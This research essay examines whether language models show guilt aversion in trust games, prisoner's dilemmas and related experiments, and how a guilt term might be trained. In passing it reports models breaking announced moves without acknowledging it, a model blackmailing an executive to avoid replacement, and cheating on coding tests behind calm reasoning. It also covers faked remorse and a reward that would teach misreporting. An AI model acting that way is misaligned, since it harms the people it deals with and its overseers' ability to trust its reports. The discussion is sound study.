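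GPT-4 cooperated more often after cooperation than after defection. Guilt aversion could explain this if GPT-4 thought that defectors expect very little, but its own predictions suggest otherwise. It predicted that people would cooperate 65 percent of the time after cooperation and 59 percent after defection. If it assumed that the first player expected the same rates, guilt alone can't explain its choices. Reciprocity can explain why it cooperated more after cooperation, but not why it still cooperated with two-thirds of defectors. It seems to have combined some reciprocity with a great deal of unconditional generosity. GPT-3.5 showed no sign of reciprocity.

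Bauer and colleagues preferred a model in which a player cares about both payoffs and puts more weight on the other player's payoff when her own is higher. It accounted for 84.5 percent of GPT-3.5's runs and 97 percent of GPT-4's, but these figures are less impressive because it also accounted for 72.5 percent of randomly generated answers. They compared the model with pure self-interest and did not test guilt aversion. They asked GPT what it expected from people (first-order beliefs) but not what it thought people expected from it.

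Their results also suggest that models show something like the false consensus effect. In the 14 runs where GPT-4 answered cooperation with defection, it predicted that about 44 percent of people would return cooperation, compared with 69 percent in the runs where it always cooperated. Comparing a model's stated beta with its choices could therefore produce the same misleading correlation as in people.

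### Copying published experiments

A model may also give half because its training data includes reports that people give half. When Cook and colleagues asked Phi 4 to explain an offer of 40 percent, it cited findings from game theory that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. But in this game the dictator kept the whole pot if the recipient refused, so acceptance was irrelevant. The model had apparently applied results from the ultimatum game to a game with different rules.

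In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) showed that two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, readily copy what they read about people. In one experiment, they invented two currencies of equal value and told the models that people preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 units of it over 12 of the other. The models then favored that currency in their own choices, though less strongly when this cost them more. In another experiment, the models read scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Models that read a paper reporting stronger loss aversion showed stronger loss aversion, even though the papers described it as a bias.

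The experiments involved no cooperation, and the models read the findings in the prompt instead of recalling them from training. Still, they raise the possibility that a model in any test of guilt aversion might copy published results it remembers. A model that recognizes the trust game and remembers Charness and Dufwenberg's results might cooperate more at a higher beta because trustees in that experiment did. A model that remembers the Stockholm results might ignore expectations. An experimenter could reduce this risk by using an unfamiliar story and unusual payoffs.

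### Do models keep their promises to each other?

Experiments on people switched partners or left messages undelivered to separate the effect of making a promise from the effect of the expectations it raises. The main experiments on promises between models do neither, so they can't show which effect matters.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small models exchange a sentence before each round of a ten-round game. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. They also reduced how often players changed their move from one round to the next, from 64 to 19 percent. Part of this change has little to do with trust, because without messages Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move after every round in more than 90 percent of its runs, even in a game where cooperating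 was always best.

The researchers also replaced the partner's latest message with irrelevant text. For Qwen, the real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points and the irrelevant text by 7. For Falcon 3 7B, irrelevant text worked as well as the real message. Some of the benefit of communication may therefore come from having any extra text in the prompt. Lorè and colleagues didn't measure whether players did what they said they would do, or what their partners expected.

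Two other experiments did compare announcements with actions. The first, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), assigned an announcement to each of nine models in one-shot games and then let the model choose its move. The models departed from the announcement in 57 percent of cases, and most models usually did so without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. Assigning the announcements avoids a problem in the human experiments, where trustworthy people may be more likely to make promises. But a model may not treat words that someone else chose as its own promise. Each announcement also changed both what the model had said and what the other players had reason to expect.

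The second experiment let the models choose their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Over ten rounds, groups of five agents wrote a private plan, announced a move and then made their real choice. A model that followed a fixed rule of honesty should have kept its word about equally often in every game, but none of the three did. Claude never broke its word in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hardworking member, but broke it 62 percent of the time in a game where one player has to give up some of its reward to spare everyone a loss. Across the games, the rate of breaking its word ranged from 15 to 97 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 10 to 99 percent for Llama.

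One of these games shows why broken promises are a poor measure of guilt. Five diners split a bill equally, and each chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone scores 3 if all choose the cheap meal and 2 if all choose the expensive one, but each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke their word more than 96 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, while Llama did the reverse. A player who dislikes lying should object to both, but a guilt-averse player has no reason to object to what Llama did, because it left the others better off than its announcement suggested.

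Conversely, when the researchers mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 in this game, the agents became honest without becoming any more cooperative. At first they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they still ordered the expensive meal but announced it truthfully. An honest warning could reduce guilt by lowering the others' expectations, but self-interested players might also stop lying once nobody believes them.

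The prompts told agents to maximize their own outcome, which works against both honesty and guilt. After each round, every agent rated how much it trusted each of the others, which came close to measuring expectations. Only the agent that gave a rating saw it. A follow-up could show an agent high or low ratings from the others before its final choice, while keeping its announcement the same.

Other evidence counts against a fixed rule of honesty. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents in a game about sustainability misstated their next move 44 percent of the time without permission to lie and 65 percent of the time with it. These figures include cases in which agents threatened an attack and then held back, which is another way to break one's word without disappointing the target.

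Apologies are also an unreliable sign of guilt. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told models how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone and let them apologize before the next. Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologized after the other player had exploited it, then continued to defect. These apologies look more like learned politeness than guilt.

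### A test with numbers

A good basis for a direct test is the trust game without the die, in which the trustee either takes 10 dollars and gives the trustor 10 or keeps 14. The prompt would tell the model that it is the trustee, that the trustor has chosen to play, and that she privately estimated a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance that it would share. Only that percentage would vary between prompts.

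Suppose the model's theta is 0.8. Keeping the money is worth 14 − 8 × beta and sharing is worth 10, so

gain from sharing = 8 × beta − 4

The gain is −2.4 when beta is 0.2, zero when it is 0.5, and +2.4 when it is 0.8. A model doesn't always choose the better option, so the prediction also needs a rule that turns gains into probabilities. A common choice is the logit rule:

probability of sharing = 1 / (1 + exp(−gain / scale))

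With a scale of 1, the model shares about 8, 50 and 92 percent of the time. A smaller scale would make the change more abrupt.

The logit rule suits language models well. A model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a raw score and draws one at random, favoring high scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that when a model answers with a single token, its choices follow the logit rule exactly. The raw scores take the place of utility, and a setting called temperature is the scale. The rule doesn't guarantee that scores rise in line with dollars, and it is only an approximation for a model that reasons before it answers. But with an open model, a researcher can read the scores directly and detect a small effect even if the model always picks the same option.

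Here is what several motives predict, using the logit rule with a scale of 1:

| Motive | Trustor expects 20% | Trustor expects 50% | Trustor expects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion, theta of 0.8 | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Guilt aversion, theta of 0.31 | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Inequality aversion | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 55% | 37% |

The second row uses the average theta that Attanasi and his coauthors estimated for people in Lyon. With a theta that low, an experimenter would need about 65 runs at each extreme to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The inequality-averse trustee minds each dollar it is ahead as much as losing 40 cents. A fixed rule such as "always split equally" also predicts a flat line. So does a rule of honesty, because the trustee has promised nothing.

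The reciprocal trustee values each dollar he gives the trustor at 0.12 times her kindness, which, by the measure described earlier, falls from 4.1 to 3.5 to 2.9 as she expects more. Sharing the 10 dollars is therefore worth 4.92, 4.20 and 3.48 to him, and costs him 4. These sensitivities are only illustrations, but the direction of each line doesn't depend on them.

Guilt aversion could be hard to detect in a model with several motives. A model with a theta of 0.8 and the inequality aversion in the table shares 96 percent of the time at the lowest expectation and almost always at the others. Many models are this generous, so a sharing rate near 100 percent at every expectation would reveal little about guilt aversion. Giving the trustee a higher payoff of 20 dollars for keeping everything solves this problem, because the same model would then share about 40, 88 and 99 percent of the time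 as the expectation rises.

### Other reasons for a rising line

If the model shared more when the stated expectation was higher, that would rule out a fixed rule, but it wouldn't prove guilt aversion. The model might respond to the number itself, which psychologists call anchoring. This is a risk because Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores reflected only random noise. To check for anchoring, the experimenter could state the same expectation as the chance of keeping the money. "She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that you will keep the money" means the same as an 80 percent chance of sharing. Guilt aversion predicts the same choice in both versions, while a model that follows the size of the number would share less in the reversed one. Some prompts should also contain an irrelevant percentage, such as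 the chance of rain.

The model might also treat the expectation as a request, since a prompt that mentions what someone expects may seem to hint at the right answer. An experimenter could test this by varying the request and the expectation independently. In one version, the trustor asks the model to share but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that it will. In another, she doesn't ask but thinks the chance is 80 percent. A compliant model would share more in the first version, while a guilt-averse model would share more in the second.

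Changing the trustor's stakes would further test guilt aversion. If sharing gave her 5 dollars instead of 10, a theta of 0.8 would imply that the model shares 31 percent of the time at the highest expectation, down from 92 percent. The gain from sharing would fall by 3.2 at the highest expectation but by only 0.8 at the lowest, where she has less to be disappointed about. A model that treats the percentage as an instruction would have no reason to respond to her stakes. An altruistic or inequality-averse model would respond, but by the same amount at every expectation.

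High expectations might also suggest that sharing is normal. To prevent this, every prompt could state that half of all trustees share, and explain that the trustor based her estimate on a small sample that happened to be unusually generous or selfish. A trustor who gives up 5 dollars when she expects only 2 also looks odd, and a model might reward her for such kindness. In some prompts, a computer rather than the trustor could therefore decide to go in. The trustee would then have no kindness to reciprocate, but a guilt-averse trustee would still care about disappointing her.

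Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different position, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another. The test should offer exactly two options, present them in both orders, and use many different wordings.

A model that passed all these checks would be guilt-averse when someone tells it what the partner expects. The checks wouldn't show whether guilt explains its ordinary cooperation, because most prompts don't mention expectations and the model has to form its own beta. Suppose a model shares 90 percent of the time with such prompts, and still shares 85 percent of the time when told that the trustor expects almost nothing. Guilt could then explain at most a small part of its cooperation. If sharing fell to 10 percent instead, guilt would be a much better explanation, especially if the model also predicted, in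 a separate conversation, that trustors usually expect a lot.

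## Can a guilt term make artificial agents cooperate?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn the most reward. A developer who wants guilt-averse agents can therefore subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when it disappoints others. Researchers have tried this kind of reward shaping on simple simulated agents. Other researchers have trained language models to follow motives such as self-interest or a moral rule, and their methods might also work for guilt.

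### Adding guilt to an agent's reward

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes its agents as the first to combine guilt aversion, beliefs about beliefs and reinforcement learning. The agents play a stag hunt, in which two hunters get 40 points each if both hunt the stag and 20 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 30 and the other gets nothing.

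Each agent keeps track of alpha, the probability that its partner will hunt the stag, and beta, the probability it thinks the partner gives to its doing so. After every round, it goes through five steps:

1. It predicts what a selfish partner would do. At a beta of 0.6, the partner would expect 24 points from the stag and 26 from hares, so the agent predicts hares.
2. It checks this prediction against what the partner did and adjusts a confidence score between 0 and 1.
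3. It moves alpha toward its prediction and beta toward its own last choice. The higher the confidence score, the bigger the move. With a score of 0.2, an agent that has just hunted the stag raises beta from 0.6 to 0.68.
4. It estimates phi, the number of points the partner expected.
5. It subtracts guilt from its own points and learns from the result.

The last two steps use these formulas:

phi = 40 × alpha × beta + 30 × (1 − alpha) × beta + 20 × (1 − alpha) × (1 − beta)

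shaped reward = own points − theta × max(0, phi − partner's points)

Suppose the partner hunts hares. If the agent does the same, both get 20 points. If the agent hunts the stag alone, it gets nothing and the partner gets 30. When phi is 25, hunting hares leaves the partner 5 points short, so the agent's shaped reward is 20 − 5 × theta, and hunting the stag is better if theta is above 4. If the partner hunts the stag, the agent should do so even without guilt, because it gets 40 points instead of 30. So when theta is above 4, hunting the stag is the best choice whatever the partner does.

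| Beta, if alpha is 0.5 | Phi | Theta needed to make the stag the best choice in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | No theta is high enough |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 2 |

The threshold stays at 2 when phi is above 30. It is this high because the agent has to give up 20 points for a non-cooperating partner to gain only 10.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that enough guilt leaves the game with only one pure equilibrium, in which both agents hunt the stag. This holds only while phi stays above 20. If both agents hunt hares and expect each other to, phi is 20 and neither has any guilt to avoid. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved that guilt can't remove an equilibrium of this kind. Guilt can steer agents away from hunting hares while their beliefs are unsettled, but it gives them no reason to switch once they have settled on it.

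The order of the steps also weakens the guilt. Suppose alpha is 0.5, beta is 0.6 and the confidence score is 0.2. An agent that has just hunted hares lowers beta to 0.48 and alpha to 0.4 before it calculates its guilt, so phi falls from 25 to about 22.6. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theory, guilt depends on what the partner expected before play, and the agent can't reduce that expectation afterwards.

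### How well did the guilty agents do?

In the first experiment, pairs of agents played this game for 500 steps from many different starting points. Guilt-averse agents that updated beta learned to cooperate more reliably than those that didn't, especially when both agents in a pair started out unlikely to hunt the stag.

In the second experiment, neural networks controlled agents on a small grid, where they could move to the stag together or catch a hare alone. Selfish agents failed to learn to cooperate whether they started near the stag or the hares. Inequality-averse and guilt-averse agents did about equally well when they started near the stag, but the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster when they started near the hares, and those that updated beta were the fastest. Adding guilt to an existing learning method also sped up cooperation in a more complex game, where agents could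 collect treasure alone or fight a beast together.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers set theta to 200 in the first experiment, more than 600 times the average that Attanasi and his coauthors estimated for people in Lyon. If phi is 25 and both agents hunt hares, each gets a shaped reward of −980, compared with 40 for catching the stag together. The experiment shows that an enormous penalty for disappointing a partner can produce cooperation. A human level of guilt could not make the stag the best choice in every case, which requires a theta of at least 2.

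A stag hunt is also an easy test, because even a selfish agent hunts the stag if it is confident that its partner will. A prisoner's dilemma would be harder. In the one described earlier, where mutual cooperation earns 10 points and mutual defection earns 5, the same formula makes cooperation the best choice in every case if phi is 8 and theta is above 1.

The design also assumes that each agent can see whether the other followed a cooperative policy. This is easy to see when an agent is standing on a hare's square. In the game with the beast, the researchers labeled an agent cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once, so an agent that attacked once and left would have counted. Language model agents that negotiate or write software together would need a much better way to recognize cooperation.

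### Guilt as a penalty for defecting

In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023; published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* in 2025) asked whether guilt would survive in a population where agents copy whoever scores well. The agents are much simpler than a language model, and each follows one of six fixed strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

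"Guilt" here means that an agent gives up some points after it defects. An agent with non-social guilt does this regardless of what its partner does. An agent with social guilt does it only if its partner also gives up points for defecting, and it may lose extra points to find this out. Some guilty agents then switch to cooperation, while others keep defecting and giving up points.

A hypothetical ten-round game illustrates why social guilt does better than non-social guilt. In each round, each agent gains 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Guilt deducts 2 points, and checking the partner deducts none. Two agents with social guilt who are willing to change both defect in the first round, lose 2 points to guilt and then cooperate for nine rounds, so each finishes with 7. Against a partner who never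 feels guilt, such an agent keeps defecting and both finish with 0. An agent with non-social guilt would lose 2 points to guilt and then cooperate with that partner for nine rounds, finishing with −11 while the partner gets 18.

The guilt penalty has to be at least as large as what an agent gives up by cooperating. Otherwise, agents that take the penalty and keep defecting do better than agents that switch to cooperating. But if the penalty is too large, agents with the guilt term gain too little from cooperating to spread and displace defectors.

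When any agent could meet any other, only social guilt survived, and only if agents lost few points by checking their partners. Social guilt did better on a grid where agents played only with their four neighbors. There, with a modest benefit from cooperation and a small loss from checking, it dominated at guilt penalties from about 1 to 8 points. In networks with a few highly connected agents, even non-social guilt became common when cooperation was very beneficial, because guilty agents formed clusters that protected them from exploiters.

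The agents' guilt is not guilt aversion, because they have no beliefs and so nobody's expectations affect it. All the guilty strategies also start by defecting, whereas a guilt-averse agent would cooperate from the start with a partner who expected it to. Social guilt is closer to reciprocity, because it depends on how the partner behaves.

The simulations do point to a weakness in guilt aversion. Social guilt survives in them because it switches off when the partner has no guilt, but the formula for guilt aversion has no such protection. Backmann and colleagues mention earlier studies in which ethical constraints made language models more cooperative but also easier to exploit.

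Social guilt also requires a way to tell whether a partner's guilt is real. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock points out that a chatbot gives up almost nothing by apologizing, so a misaligned AI could fake remorse and then do the same thing again.

### What happens when apologies cost something?

Ufeoshi and colleagues, who showed that some models apologize even after cooperating, also studied apologies in which a model takes over some of the other player's penalty points. They told two copies of the same model how a round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each apologize in this way, and then had both choose their next move. In the standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the cooperator gets 10.

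The table shows what the models did after they had defected against a partner who cooperated. There were 30 trials per model.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 points | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 points | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 points | 3% |

Paying was not a reliable sign that a model would cooperate. Mistral paid every time but then defected in 12 of the 30 trials. Among the Claude pairs, both players cooperated more often after an apology without a payment (56 percent) than after one with a payment. Gemini cooperated after all 22 of its unpaid apologies, but the other copy of Gemini defected in 18 of those trials. Payment may have helped persuade the other copy to cooperate, but the researchers caution that these comparisons can't show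 cause and effect because the models chose when to pay.

GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude never paid after both players had defected. Guilt aversion could explain this, since a partner who expected mutual defection wasn't let down. Inequality aversion could too, because the penalties were already equal.

The size of the payments fits inequality aversion better than guilt aversion. In two of the three versions of the game, a partner who had counted on mutual cooperation expected a penalty of 2 and got 10. Each point paid adds one point to the payer's penalty and reduces the partner's disappointment by one, so a guilt-averse model should pay nothing if its theta is below 1 and all 8 points if it is above 1. Paying 5 makes the two penalties equal. The average payments were between 3.5 and 5 points, and in one trial Gemini wrote that it was sharing the penalty equally. However, the payments were hypothetical,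 since the experiment ended after the next move and the adjusted penalties had no effect.

Some failures look more like confusion than insincerity. Claude sometimes proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection.

### Training a model to follow a utility function

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) wrote down a utility function, calculated the choices it implied and trained GPT-4o on those choices.

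The untrained model, GPT-4o, first played a prisoner's dilemma with moves in sequence, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. The comparison group was 112 people from an earlier experiment. GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did and changed its choices less when the payoffs changed. Human trustees shared 18 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o shared 86 to 100 percent of the time. It also predicted that only 64 percent of other trustees would share.

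The researchers then told GPT-4o in a prompt that it was either purely self-interested or balanced self-interest with a moral rule. It cooperated at high rates in both cases and still didn't respond to payoffs as either motive would require. But the prompts described the motives only briefly and didn't include an explicit formula. Newer models may also follow such instructions better, as some did when given a selfish goal in the collective-risk game.

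Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, worked better. Lu and colleagues made one version of GPT-4o selfish and another "moral" in a sense that goes back to Immanuel Kant. The moral version gives equal weight to its expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy:

utility = 0.5 × expected payoff + 0.5 × payoff if the other player did the same

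Each version learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In one, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. A selfish second player always defects, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 more than 34. A selfish first player has to guess how the second will respond. The training examples use an assumed cooperation rate of 28 percent after the first player cooperates and 11 percent after the first player defects. At those rates, a selfish first player cooperates because the expected payoff is 47.16 points, compared with 43.72 for defecting.

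The moral player also considers what would happen if both players used its strategy. If both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, each averages 62 points over the two roles. If both instead return cooperation when moving second, each gets 81. That difference outweighs the small gain from exploiting a cooperator, so the moral player returns cooperation. Each training example contained the full calculation as well as the answer.

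| How often the player cooperated | People | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game, as trustor | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game, as trustee | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

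The training clearly changed how GPT-4o played the prisoner's dilemma, but the change carried over only partly to the trust game. A selfish trustee should never share, yet the version trained to be selfish shared more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points out of 100, although rejecting left it with less. It seems to have learned selfish moves for one kind of game without becoming fully selfish.

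### Did the training carry over outside games?

Lu and colleagues also gave both versions moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both versions and the untrained model answered that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. They differed when asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy a car that saves as many lives as possible. The selfish version's average rating was 20 with a family member in the car and 87.5 with a coworker. The moral version's ratings were about 66 and 67.

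The selfish version's willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers was zero when a family member was on board. A self-interested buyer should want that car, so this result conflicts with the researchers' view that the selfish version's answers are a sign of self-interest.

The last test was a market with two competing sellers. Under ordinary competition, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.93. Lu and colleagues ran three simulations of 300 rounds for each combination of version and prompt.

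| Average price near the end | Prompt stresses long-run profit | Prompt encourages undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two selfish versions | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral versions | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral version's lower prices are good for customers, and the researchers describe them as consistent with its Kantian preferences, but the utility function it learned from implies higher prices. A seller who asks "what if my competitor did the same?" should want a price above the competitive level, because both sellers earn more that way and the formula doesn't include customers. The moral version may have learned a general idea of fairness from its training rather than the formula. A model trained on guilt aversion could likewise learn to be nice without learning to care what its partner expects.

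### Rewarding moral choices

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and received one of several rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own points, and the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. A rule-based reward subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a player who had just cooperated.

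The model learned to defect with the selfish reward and to cooperate with the utilitarian reward. It almost never defected against a cooperator when trained with the rule-based penalty. A model trained first on the selfish reward and then on a moral reward partly unlearned its selfish strategy.

The rule-based penalty resembles the guilt in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations, since an agent loses a fixed amount for a bad act, regardless of what the other player expected.

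Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, and the rule carried over well. The utilitarian model kept cooperating even in a game where defection produced the highest total payoff, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the total. The models had also attached meanings to the labels "action1" and "action2". They handled new labels, but their behavior changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the old ones.

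The choice of training game may matter as much as the reward. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model on moral rewards in repeated public-goods games reduced harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated settings. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect, and public-goods games had it only when their complexity suited the model's ability.

Developers can also reward moral reasoning outside games. *MoralReason* (2025) trained a model on written dilemmas to agree with utilitarianism, which raised its agreement score on unfamiliar dilemmas from about 0.21 to 0.96. Training on duty-based ethics raised the corresponding score to only 0.66, and training on virtue ethics was harder still.

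*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* describes rewards of this kind as transparent and cheap, but simple and inflexible. A guilt term would be more flexible in one respect, because its penalty would change with the partner's expectations.

### A proposal for training guilt aversion

Lu and colleagues' method could be adapted to guilt aversion by replacing the utility function in the training examples with a guilt-averse one. They did not try this, and it would require more than changing the formula.

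In their example, the first player has cooperated, and the second can either cooperate too, which gives each of them 81, or defect, which gives the second player 90 and the first 34. If the first player thought the second would cooperate with probability beta, she expected 34 + 47 × beta. Defecting gains the second player 9 points but leaves the first player 47 × beta short of what she expected, so a guilt-averse second player cooperates if theta × beta is above about 0.19.

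The first requirement is a source for the first player's expectation. The original examples contain beliefs about what other players will do, but not about what those players expect, and the numbers never change. The new prompts would have to state what the first player expected, ideally using guesses that real people made in experiments.

It would be a mistake to calculate the reward from the model's own estimate of beta. Under a guilt penalty, a model earns more by reporting that nobody expected anything, so reinforcement learning would teach it to report that. Nguyen's agents couldn't do this deliberately because a fixed rule updated their beliefs. A model that can send messages might also learn to warn its partner not to expect much and then keep the money.

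In most real situations, the trained model would have to estimate on its own what other people expect. GPT-5.4 did this poorly in the hide-and-seek game described earlier, so a model could learn the formula perfectly and still let people down.

The second requirement is a value for theta. In the example, it determines how likely the first player must have thought cooperation was:

| Theta | Cooperates if beta is above |
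|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never cooperates |
| 0.31 (average in Lyon) | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 200 (Nguyen's agents) | 0.001 |

With a theta of 200, expectations hardly matter, and the developer could get much the same result by training the model always to cooperate. A theta of 1 is a natural upper limit because, at or below it, acting on guilt never reduces the total payoff. Above it, an agent may give up more than it saves the other player, as Nguyen's agents do when they hunt the stag alone.

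The third requirement is a set of examples in which only beta varies. With a theta of 0.31, the right answer in the example is to defect when beta is 0.4 and to cooperate when it is 0.8. Selfishness, altruism and inequality aversion each give an answer that doesn't change between the two values, so a model can learn the difference only by using beta. To prevent anchoring, some prompts should state the chance of defection instead of beta.

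A developer could also use the formula as a reward in reinforcement learning, as Tennant and colleagues did with theirs. Public-goods games might be the best place to start, given the results in *Pedagogical Games*. Trying the formula in a prompt first would be worthwhile, since a newer model might be able to apply it without training.

The trust-game test proposed earlier could show whether the developer's chosen method had worked, as long as the model hadn't trained on that game. More cooperation overall would not be enough to show success. Without guilt training, GPT-4o already shared 95 percent of the time as a trustee, so successful training would probably make it share less, by teaching it to keep the money when the trustor expected little. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas and trust games. A guilt term could make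 models like those cooperate more, but only with partners who already expected some cooperation.

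## Where does the comparison with human guilt break down?

If training gave a model a working guilt term, the model would choose as a guilt-averse person does in the trust game, sharing with trustors who expected a lot and keeping the money when they expected little. But the reasons for its choices could be very different, and some weaknesses of human guilt could become more serious in software.

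### Does guilt have to feel bad?

Baumeister and his coauthors describe guilt as an unpleasant state that people try to escape, but the economic theory doesn't require any feeling. A guilt-averse trustee only has to choose as if the trustor's disappointment cost him money. The theory could therefore still describe language models' choices if they have no feelings.

Models do have internal patterns that correspond to emotions and affect their behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions to get that emotion's vector. The vector for "guilty" makes words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed"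 more likely.

Researchers can test how a vector affects a model by adding it to the model's activity, which is called steering. In one set of tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model used blackmail 22 percent of the time. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, while steering with "calm" reduced it to zero. The paper also reports that steering changed the behavior of much smaller models.

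The "desperate" vector also made Claude cheat more on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, notes that the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical while it cheated. A model's tone is therefore a poor guide to the patterns that drive its choices.

These experiments don't show whether Claude feels anything, as the researchers emphasize. They also don't show that it is guilt-averse, because the blackmail and cheating tests Anthropic describes used vectors for other emotions. A more relevant experiment would be to steer with the "guilty" vector in a trust game while varying what the trustor expects. If the vector acts like theta, it should increase the benefit of sharing most when she expects a lot and not at all when she expects nothing. If it had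 the same effect whatever she expected, it would be closer to general generosity.

In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model to be more forgiving made its choices in trust games less forgiving. The model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and cautiously sent small amounts, around 30 dollars. In other cases, strong steering made the model's language more forgiving without changing its behavior much. A "guilty" vector might likewise produce apologies or caution instead of sharing.

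Human guilt can also last, and it leads people to make amends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that Claude has a lasting emotional state. Its emotion vectors track the emotions relevant to the current text, including those of a character in a story, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

Models don't reliably make amends either. Ufeoshi and colleagues asked models to choose a reason for their decision about whether to apologize. When a model had just exploited its partner and chose "repair trust", both players cooperated in the next round about 74 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.8, but only 23 percent for Mistral Large 3. This is less of a problem for guilt aversion than for guilt in general, because guilt aversion is about avoiding the harm. But it matters in a long relationship, where a partner who has been let down needs to know whether it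 will happen again.

### What does a model give up?

A human trustee who shares gives up 4 dollars that he could have spent, while a model gives up nothing because the dollars exist only in the prompt. Theta is supposed to measure how much of their own payoff players will sacrifice to avoid disappointing someone, so it's unclear what theta measures when there is no sacrifice.

A defender of the comparison could reply that economists infer preferences from choices. If a model consistently trades imaginary dollars against disappointment, and the pattern predicts what it does when its choices have consequences, theta is a useful description. Imaginary stakes can be informative with people too. In the 2025 experiment by Attanasi, Battigalli and their coauthors, trustees' answers about hypothetical repayments helped predict whether they shared real money.

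The reply depends on models having reasonably stable preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models by having them choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the two kinds of task required the same amount of text.

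The researchers also checked how often a model's choices went in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. When models chose which questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer circles (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this trend may arise because some models tended to choose whichever option was in a particular position. Without the models most biased in this way, the correlation was still −0.60 for questions, but for occupational tasks it was only −0.25 and not statistically significant.

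Capable models therefore seem to have fairly consistent preferences about some kinds of work, which suggests a way to give a guilt experiment real consequences. Two agents could split the work of converting 120 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The model would choose to take either 80 or 40, leaving the rest to its partner, and would then have to do its share. The experiment would vary only how many the partner expected to be left with.

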